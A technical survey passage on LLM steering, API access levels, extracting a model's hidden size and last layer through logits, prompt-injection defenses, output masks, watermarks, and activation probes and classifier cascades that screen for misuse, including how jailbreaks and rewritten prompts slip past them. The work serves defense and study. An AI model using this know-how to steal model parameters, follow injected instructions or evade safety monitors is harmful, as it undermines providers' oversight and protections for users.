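| Heyman and Vandeputte's steering | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Wrong labels caused some of the autoencoders' poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labeled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. Their features scored about as well as LoRA but below prompting. These scores are only loosely comparable with the original result, because the new labels were also easier to satisfy by prompting.

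Heyman and Vandeputte beat prompting by imitating it. They measured how an instruction changes the activations at each token of an answer, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. A fixed vector can't reproduce this, so they let the strength depend on the activation,

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + c)\,v$$

and trained $w$, $c$ and $v$ at every layer to match the effect of the instruction. On another benchmark, which asks for particular formats, their method didn't consistently beat prompting, but steering and prompting together beat prompting alone.

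The broadest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on knowledge, math, fluency, bias, truthfulness and refusals. No steering method beat prompting overall. Those that expressed the target concept more strongly also did more damage. On English requests to Gemma-2-2B, for example, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept rating by 1.31 points, against 0.96 for prompting, but lowered the relevance rating by 0.48 points, against 0.11.

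Chat models learn tasks like working a concept into an answer from instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found cases where steering did better. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a math answer in a box. Steering was stronger at making models refuse harmful requests and write math answers in plain text, although the models seem inclined to box those answers.

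Zhu and Zhu also question the usual practice of steering every token. They steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, and often kept most of the effect with less loss of general ability. Their theory partly explains this. They prove that, under mild conditions, changing one existing token's vector can have the same effect within one attention head as adding a token to the prompt, with everything else held fixed. Yang and colleagues' comparison of 23 methods did not include this kind of brief steering, so its side effects on their wider set of measures are unknown.

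A single edit can influence an answer hundreds of tokens later, but it is unclear how. The edited token's keys and values stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them. The edit also changes the first words of the answer, and a model whose answer begins with "Sorry" may continue to refuse for that reason alone.

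## What users can reach through an API

Using a probe or steering vector requires access to the model's activations. Most people use the strongest models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers and get answers back. The provider decides which parts of the network those requests can reach.

### Five levels of access

Most commercial APIs return text, and a few also return probabilities or let customers fine-tune a model. Researchers can get more access through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs open-weight models and lets users read and modify the models' activations remotely.

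| Access | Can read | Can write | Can train | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Generated text | Nothing beyond the prompt | Nothing | GPT-6 Astra |
| Text with token probabilities | Also the probability of each generated token, sometimes with a few alternatives | Nothing, or an amount added to chosen logits | Nothing | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Generated text | Nothing beyond the prompt | Weights inside the provider's copy, using the customer's examples | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
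| Remote access to activations | Activations throughout the model | The same activations, for one run | Probes and other tools outside the model | Open-weight models on NDIF |
| Downloaded weights | Every weight and activation | Every activation | Every weight | Llama-3.1-8B |

The levels of access are not strictly cumulative. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model changes its weights without seeing them. NDIF lets users see activations, but their work does not change the shared model.

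*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the remote service works. A researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code that names the activations to save or replace. The NNsight software turns this code into a graph of interventions and sends it to a server, which applies the interventions while the model runs. The agreement experiment from earlier, which overwrites the vector at " report" with the one from " reports", could run this way on a model too large for the researcher's own computer. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart built on the same software.

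These services save researchers the cost of hardware, but they don't give access to the internals of any model whose weights are secret. A company that keeps its architecture secret has a reason not to offer this access, since a single residual stream vector would reveal the model's hidden size.

### What providers still offer

Few of the leading models still return token probabilities. Google added them to Vertex AI in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why Gemini chose one word over another. About a year later, a developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that they worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for newer models. A reply said that this was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return them.

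OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without support for log probabilities or custom temperature and top-p values, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude with OpenAI's software, lists requests for log probabilities and changes to individual logits as ignored. Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1.

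Some measurements are harder when an API returns only text. A researcher who can see the model's probabilities needs one request to measure how strongly it prefers " has" to " have". With text alone, the researcher has to generate the next word many times and count the results. After 1,000 samples, an estimate near 50% still has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and a word with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not have appeared.

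OpenAI is phasing out hosted fine-tuning, while Google is expanding it. OpenAI closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no customer can start a new training job. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is on 14 January 2027. Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

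Fine-tuning Gemini produces new parameters that Google Cloud combines with the original model. For open models such as Llama 3.1, customers can choose between full fine-tuning and LoRA, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. In both cases the provider runs the training and can refuse a dataset or withdraw the tuned model, but it can't do either once a customer has downloaded the weights.

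### Why the output layer reveals the hidden size

The last step of a transformer multiplies the normalized stream vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Take a tiny model with a hidden size $d$ of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens:

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose three prompts lead to three final vectors, all of the same length, as they would be after a norm with equal gains. The model then computes these logits:

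| Prompt | Final vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| B | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Row C is exactly 0.8 times row A plus 0.6 times row B. A fourth prompt would also give a combination of A and B, and so would a millionth, because the five logits always come from two numbers. If $H$ holds the final vectors of $n$ prompts as columns, the table of all their logits is $W_U H$, and

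$$\mathrm{rank}(W_U H) \le d$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, each prompt gives a vector of 128,256 logits, but these vectors all lie in a subspace of 4,096 dimensions, which is the model's hidden size $d$. Someone who sees only the logits can therefore find $d$ by counting how many of the vectors are linearly independent, provided the prompts are varied enough.

Log probabilities leak almost as much. The log of a softmax subtracts the same number from every logit of a prompt,

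$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_s \exp(z_s)$$

which can raise the rank by at most one. Changing the temperature only rescales the logits, so it doesn't help to hide anything.

The logits also reveal part of $W_U$ itself, though never all of it. For any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$,

$$W_U h = (W_U G)(G^{-1} h)$$

so a model with the matrix $W_U G$ and correspondingly changed final vectors would produce identical outputs. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how the norm narrows this down. Final vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, and its shape fixes $G$ up to a rotation or reflection. The dot products between the rows of $W_U$ are then known, because a rotation doesn't change them. An outsider could see which tokens have similar rows, but couldn't apply a logit lens, since that also requires activations.

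### Recovering the last layer of commercial models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this was a practical problem. With OpenAI's permission, they studied five of its models available in January 2024. They recovered the whole unembedding matrix of two old models, ada and babbage, up to the unavoidable $G$, for under $20. The hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048, which nobody outside OpenAI had been able to confirm. They also found the exact hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but agreed not to publish them.

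On open models, whose hidden sizes are public, the method's estimate was usually within one or two of the true hidden size. The exception was GPT-2 small, which has a hidden size of 768, but the method estimated 757. Carlini and colleagues found that its outputs use only 757 dimensions. The rank is the number of dimensions that reach the output, so it can be lower than the configured hidden size.

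In Llama-3.1-8B, the unembedding holds about 6.5% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go on to recover the layers below it, because those are nonlinear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the matrix they had recovered. It is probably most useful to a competitor because it reveals the hidden size, which tends to grow with the total number of parameters.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack, which relied on logit bias, an option that lets a user add a chosen amount to a token's logit. Removing this option is the simplest defense, but developers used it for legitimate purposes such as keeping answers in a required format. Another proposed defense leaves the API unchanged and appends random numbers to the final vector, with matching extra columns in the unembedding. These additions don't noticeably affect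 the text, but they make the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 small appear to have 1,024 dimensions.

### What outsiders can still estimate

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) present NightVision, a method for inferring a model's architectural properties when an API returns only the log probability of each token it generates. NightVision estimates the hidden size from these probabilities, then uses that estimate and response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters. They tested it in July 2026 on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters.

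The estimated hidden size was off by 23% on average, or 9% for mixture-of-experts models. It was exactly right for 4 of the 32 models and within 10% for 12. When Ellis and colleagues supplied the true hidden size, the estimated layer and parameter counts were off by about 53% on average for models above 3 billion parameters. The errors often exceeded 100% for smaller models.

These estimates are rough and expensive. NightVision typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, at 12 to 190 times the cost of the 2024 method. At OpenAI's price of $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol, 400 billion tokens would cost $800,000 before discounts. Even the largest budget was too small to show the full hidden size of Llama-3.1-8B.

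The newest commercial models return even less information to users. GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 3 models don't provide the one log probability per token that NightVision needs. Response times are harder to hide, but NightVision uses them together with the model's hidden size, which it gets from the log probabilities. Its results give providers good reason to be cautious about restoring even a single log probability, but they are weak evidence that anyone can now measure the leading models this way.

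Text alone also gives some indication of a model's size, since larger models can memorize more. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses this to estimate minimum sizes for 21 closed models, including 217 billion parameters for GPT-5.3-chat. For Claude Sonnet 4, the paper's two methods give minimums of 281 and 405 billion. Both could be valid lower bounds, but the gap shows how loose such bounds can be.

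### Marking instructions apart from data

An API also gives its provider control over the model's input, where text is converted to embeddings, and its output, where tokens are sampled. The main problem at the input is prompt injection. If a user asks an assistant to summarize an email that contains the sentence "Forward this to everyone", the model may follow it as an instruction.

As a precaution, providers usually surround each part of the input with reserved tokens, such as the marker that opens a user's turn. Their software can ensure that ordinary text never becomes one of these tokens, so the author of an email given to the model can't fake the start of a new turn. But this restricts only who can write the markers. The word "Forward" has the same embedding in the email as in the user's request, and the model has to infer from the context whether to act on it.

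Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the embeddings themselves. They leave instruction tokens as they are and rotate the embedding of every data token by a quarter turn, in pairs of entries:

$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots) \rightarrow (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \dots)$$

A token with the embedding (0.3, 0.8) enters the model as (−0.8, 0.3) when it is data. The new vector has the same length and is at a right angle to the old one, so each token has two clearly different forms and the model needs no extra parameters. A pretrained model has not been trained on the rotated form, so it needs fine-tuning to learn that rotation marks a token as data.

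Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with reserved tokens and a prompt explaining which part of the input was instructions and which was data. They then inserted an unrelated instruction into either part and scored each model on following it in the instructions and ignoring it in the data. Rotation raised this score by 12.3 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B), with little change in usefulness for most models.

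Rotation also made prompt injection less successful. The average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks, and from 45% to 36% on the test where rotation helped least. An earlier method that adds one learned vector to all data embeddings, much like a steering vector at the input, did barely better than reserved tokens. Zverev and colleagues found that this method preserved the difference between instructions and data less well in deeper layers.

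The rotation is a label that the model has learned to use, rather than a barrier, and more than a third of attacks still succeed on one test. Attention heads can still copy anything from the email, as they must to summarize it, and if the model follows an instruction in the email, it can still use all its abilities to carry it out. The method also requires the provider's software to track where each token came from. An email program can do this, but a chat service can't determine whether a user wrote a paragraph or pasted it from a website.

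### Masks on the next token

A provider can forbid tokens by adding minus infinity to their logits before the softmax, just as the causal mask does to the attention scores for later positions. In the five-token model, prompt C gives token 5 a probability of 82% and token 3 a probability of 11%. Forbidding token 5 reduces its probability to zero and raises token 3's to 61%. The remaining tokens keep their proportions, so token 3 is still about 2.7 times as likely as token 1.

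The set of permitted tokens can change at every step. To guarantee that an answer is valid JSON, a common data format, software can work out which tokens the format allows next and mask the others. Anthropic's API can guarantee that output conforms to a customer's schema, and such guarantees usually rely on this kind of mask. Carlini and colleagues also suggested replacing logit bias with a fixed list of forbidden tokens, because this preserves some of the legitimate uses and would have prevented their attack.

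A mask can reliably prevent a model from outputting specific tokens, but it is much less reliable at preventing the model from expressing a particular meaning. If a provider forbids the token " has", the model can still write " h" followed by "as". If the provider forbids more tokens, the model can still use synonyms or other languages. Masks are most restrictive when they permit very few tokens. For example, a model that can answer only "yes" or "no" can't write malware, but it can still confirm whether someone else's malware will work.

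The mask acts after the model has computed all its logits, so it changes neither the weights nor the activations at that position. If the model was about to write "spider", a J-lens would still find "spider" in the middle layers. The mask affects later positions only through the text, because the token the software chose instead becomes part of the model's input.

### Watermarks

A watermark changes how the software chooses among the tokens that the model considers likely. Claude's is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, developed at Google DeepMind. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

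1. Combine a secret key with the last four tokens to get a random seed.
2. Use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.
3. Draw two candidates from the model's own distribution and keep the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie.

The full version repeats the contest as a tournament of up to 30 rounds, each with a new set of scores. Someone with the key can recompute the scores for a text and average them. The average is about ½ for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text.

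Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. If only "grey" has a score of 1, it wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its probability rises to $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. If only "overcast" has a score of 1, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If the scores are equal, it stays at 0.4. The four cases are equally common over many seeds, and

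$$\frac{0.64 + 0.16 + 0.4 + 0.4}{4} = 0.4$$

so on average the watermark doesn't favor either word. The scores of the chosen words do shift. Two different candidates have an average best score of ¾, and two identical ones have ½, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \sum_t p_t^2\right)$$

This is 0.62 in the example, but only 0.505 if one word has a probability of 99%. The average score of 100 unmarked tokens typically varies by about 0.05, so even 100 choices as open as the one in the example would give only moderately strong evidence from a single round. More rounds and longer texts make the evidence stronger. The formula also explains why Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) warns that the mark is sparse in facts and code, where often only one token is right.

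Google tested text watermarking on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and users' ratings showed no significant loss of quality. Anthropic announced its own version in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. At that time, OpenAI was focusing on marking images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

A watermark partly limits a user's ability to pass off long, unedited passages as human work, but unlike a mask, it doesn't prevent the model from writing anything. Rewriting every word removes the mark, and a person's own text can acquire one if Claude translates it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that unusual sampling settings can also weaken the mark in some older Claude models. Newer models reject those settings.

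The watermark does not change the weights or logits, so a company can add it to a trained model without retraining. But like an output mask or a filter on finished text, it works only if the provider runs the software.

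## Access decisions based on activations

A customer of a commercial API can't see the model's activations, but the provider computes them for every token anyway. The provider can attach a probe to them and use its score to decide whether to release an answer. Anthropic developed such a system to keep Claude from helping with weapons of mass destruction, and Google uses probes in Gemini against cyberattacks. Other researchers have proposed changing the activations based on what each user is allowed to see.

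### What a probe costs

A second language model can screen a conversation by reading it, but this is expensive because the second model has to process all the text again. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

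A linear probe reuses work the main model has already done. It needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation entry it reads, so a probe on all $L$ layers of a model with hidden size $d$ takes about $2Ld$ operations per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is

$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 = 262{,}144$$

The model performs about two operations per weight, or 16 billion per token, not counting the comparisons between positions in attention. The probe therefore adds less than 0.002% to the computation.

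The arithmetic is the cheap part. To block text before a user sees it, the provider's software has to do the following for each token:

1. Run the model and copy the chosen activations to the probe.
2. Hold the new token back until the probe's score arrives.
3. Release the token if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise, stop the answer or send the conversation for a closer check.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this inside vLLM, a widely used program for running models. vLLM processes tokens from many users in one batch, so the library has to work out at every step which row of activations belongs to which user. It also has to give the probe the whole residual stream. For Llama models, vLLM returns a layer's MLP output separately from the rest of the stream, so code that copies only the first returned value gives the probe just the MLP output.

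After a probe triggers a stop, vLLM usually computes at least one more token. The operator has to decide what happens if the probe crashes or takes too long. Letting the answer continue keeps the service running, while stopping it prevents unchecked text from getting out. Khatri recommends stopping the answer when the probe guards against something dangerous.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the delay on Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four GPUs, holding back tokens reduced total output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss in total output to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about a fifth.

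### Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe on the residual stream at every layer. At each token, the probe produces a logit $z_t$ that measures how harmful the exchange looks so far.

Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to score it token by token. If two conversations begin with the same chemistry question and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary loss would push the probe toward a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

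Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They first averaged the logits over the last 16 tokens to get $\bar{z}_t$, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. They then weighted each token's loss by how harmful the probe considered it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\left(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\right), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar{z}_s)}$$

Here $y$ is the label for the exchange and BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. If three tokens have smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets 98.7% of the weight. In a harmful conversation, the probe can then rate the innocent opening as harmless with almost no increase in the loss. In a harmless conversation, one confident false alarm dominates the loss, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to interrupt the answer. Removing either change made the probe worse, and removing both made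 it worse still.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to get around Claude's safeguards. The threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the harmful answers, and probes on fewer layers always did worse. The all-layer probe nearly matched a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

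The probe and the classifier also made different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and averaging them worked much better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the averaging weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

In the final system, the probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on both:

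$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7. With a threshold of zero, the probe alone would block the answer, but the full system would release it.

A two-stage arrangement like this is called a cascade. If the stages cost $C_1$ and $C_2$ per exchange and the first escalates a fraction $f$, the average cost is

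$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

The first stage of an earlier Anthropic cascade was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. With $C_2 = 1$, the cascade used $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units of compute, most of it in the first stage. Using a probe that needs almost no compute, with $f = 0.055$, reduces the total to 0.055, about an eighth as much. This matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

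The comparison covers four systems. An approach counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
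| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version of the classifiers.

The probe system flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic to Sonnet 4.5, only about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the version of the older design in the table. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% it published for the original classifiers in 2025. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

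The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the probe system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. At the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, but if the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The comparison is also limited because the systems protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over time. Testers in the program found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers either, but experts outside the program later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

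### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind's probes use activations from one layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify only the user's input, so the provider can make an access decision before the model writes anything. They would miss a harmful answer to a prompt that looked innocent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini.

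The main difficulty was prompt length. The probes were trained on short prompts, but Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, and a probe has to combine every token's score into one. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose 100 tokens about an attack score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, which is a clear warning. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without those 100 tokens.

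An attention probe is meant to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. Like an attention head, it gives each token a weight through a softmax, then averages the tokens' values using those weights. But the key token's weight also gets diluted as the number of tokens grows. If the key token has an attention score of 8 and all others have 0, it gets 94% of the weight among 200 tokens but only 0.3% among 900,000.

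Taking a maximum instead of an average removes the dilution. The MultiMax probe passes each activation through a small MLP to get $y_j$, then adds up the highest value found by each of its heads:

$$f = \sum_{h} \max_j \left(v_h \cdot y_j\right)$$

A maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt would trigger an alarm 0.02% of the time at 200 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens.

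The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens, then the highest of these averages:

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

A short harmful passage can fill a window however long the prompt is, while a single odd token usually can't. The results follow the arithmetic closely:

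| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, 10-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
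| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error covers nine kinds of test data and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A provider with other priorities might choose a different probe.

The second row uses the method that Cunningham and colleagues proposed in 2025 for the same problem. It did poorly here, but this is weak evidence about Anthropic's current probe, which smooths its scores during training and uses activations from every layer.

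Training on long prompts also solved the problem, and the resulting probe did slightly better than the selected one. It cost 22 times as much to train, mainly because the activations are so large. One layer's activations for a million-token prompt take about 8 GB at Llama-3.1-8B's hidden size and 16 bits per number. The expense might still be worthwhile for a company that rarely retrains its probes.

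### Deferring to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but with two thresholds where Anthropic's probe has one:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The probe can flag a prompt by itself when it is confident, whereas Anthropic's probe can only clear an exchange or escalate it. When the probe's score is in the uncertain range, the language model's output replaces it, whereas Anthropic's system averages the two.

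A cascade that used the probe and sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap at most settings, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

In both companies' systems, the probe passes only what it flags to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that good results on a fixed test set may not last if attackers find it easier to get past the lightweight first stage. They also thought probes might be less robust than separate classifiers, because a probe is part of the model under attack. Anthropic now argues the opposite, that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. The 1,736 hours of testing can't show which view is right, because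 testers faced the probe and the classifier together.

In Google's tests, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks and Flash missed 21% when another model had rewritten the prompts to hide their purpose. The probes need little enough compute to screen all traffic, which should stop many careless attempts. But Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defense, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

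### Finding the harmful part of a long session

An AI agent may work for hours on someone's computer, and one harmful step shouldn't block everything else it does. The probe that Alfano and colleagues trained for Beam is meant to find that step. They split 52,387 training conversations into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label over a million chunks as harmful or harmless. The probe reads a single layer and has about 350,000 parameters. It keeps a small memory that it updates at each token, rather than pooling all the tokens at the end, so its score can rise at a harmful request and fall again if the model refuses.

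A probe trained with a label for each chunk scored 0.900 at picking out harmful requests, while the same probe trained with one label per conversation scored 0.641, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm (0.958 against 0.947), so the right labels depend on whether the provider wants to stop a single step or review a whole session.

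With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe flagged 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations. Kimi K3, given the text and a written policy, flagged 72.7%. Part of the gap is due to training, since the probe was trained for this task and Kimi was not. The gap nearly disappeared for whole conversations, with the probe flagging 94.1% and Kimi 92.6%. On standalone requests, the text classifiers did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

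Reflection's and Google's probes each read one layer, although Anthropic found that reading more layers always helped. The designs differ in too many other ways to show which choice is better. Extra layers may help a linear probe most, because it can only take a weighted sum of the activations it reads. Kramár and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation.

### Different limits for different users

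A provider can change a classifier's threshold without retraining anything, whether the classifier reads activations or text. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests it would prefer to allow, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It expects to block even legitimate penetration testing until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. A provider can also apply different rules to different customers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, classifiers run in real time on released models, while some outside organizations test models with reduced safeguards.

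Businesses often need finer distinctions. A nurse and an accountant may ask the same question about a patient, and each should get only the part of the answer they are allowed to see. Two methods from 2026 try to enforce this by editing activations.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, don't train any weights. They run sample questions for each permission class $p$, such as finance or legal, and average the activations at the last token of the question. The average at layer $\ell$, $c_p^{(\ell)}$, is the class's anchor. When a user with permission $p$ asks something, the software measures how far the new activations $h^{(\ell)}$ are from that user's anchors:

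$$S = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \left\lVert h^{(\ell)} - c_p^{(\ell)} \right\rVert$$

where $w_\ell$ sets the importance of each layer. If $S$ is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the software refuses. In between, it steers the activation toward the user's anchor and slightly away from the anchors of forbidden classes $j$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_j (c_j - h)$$

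Unlike a fixed steering vector, this edit depends on the current activation. In an invented example with one forbidden class, the activation is $h = (1.5, 0.5)$, the permitted anchor is $(0, 2)$ and the forbidden anchor is $(2, 0)$. The recommended strengths, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.02$, move the activation to $(0.59, 1.41)$, more than halfway to the permitted anchor. The edit is quite blunt, because it also removes more than half of whatever else distinguished this question from the average one.

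Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on invented questions for five company departments. Prompts designed to get around the restrictions succeeded 8 to 10% of the time, compared with 28 to 31% when the restrictions were written only in the system prompt. Answers took 10 to 25% longer.

It is unclear how much of this comes from steering. When Zhang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, the rate of violations showed no trend. It was 0.013 both with no pull toward the permitted anchor and at the recommended strength. Removing the push away from forbidden anchors made no difference either. Most of the effect may therefore come from the refusals for distant activations. The method also covers only single questions, so it doesn't track what a user could piece together over a conversation.

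### A small subspace for permissions

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a narrower edit. It compares activations for the same question with and without a system prompt describing the user's permissions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of 4,096 directions captured 80% of the variation in these differences, and 220 captured 95%.

Their method therefore changes only a few directions. The rows of a trained matrix $R$ span a subspace that all permissions share, and $z = Rh$ gives the activation's coordinates in it. For permission $k$, the software replaces $z$ with $\tilde{z}_k$ and leaves everything outside the subspace alone:

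$$h' = h + \alpha R^{\top}(\tilde{z}_k - z)$$

In the offset version,

$$\tilde{z}_k = W_k z + b_k$$

which is close to ReFT with a separate $W_k$ and $b_k$ for each permission. In the gated version,

$$\tilde{z}_k = \sigma(W_k z + b_k) \odot z$$

The gated version multiplies each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1. It can weaken a coordinate but can't reverse its sign or add anything to it, so it is the more conservative of the two versions. For Llama, the trained parameters make up 0.0018% of the model, or about 145,000 parameters.

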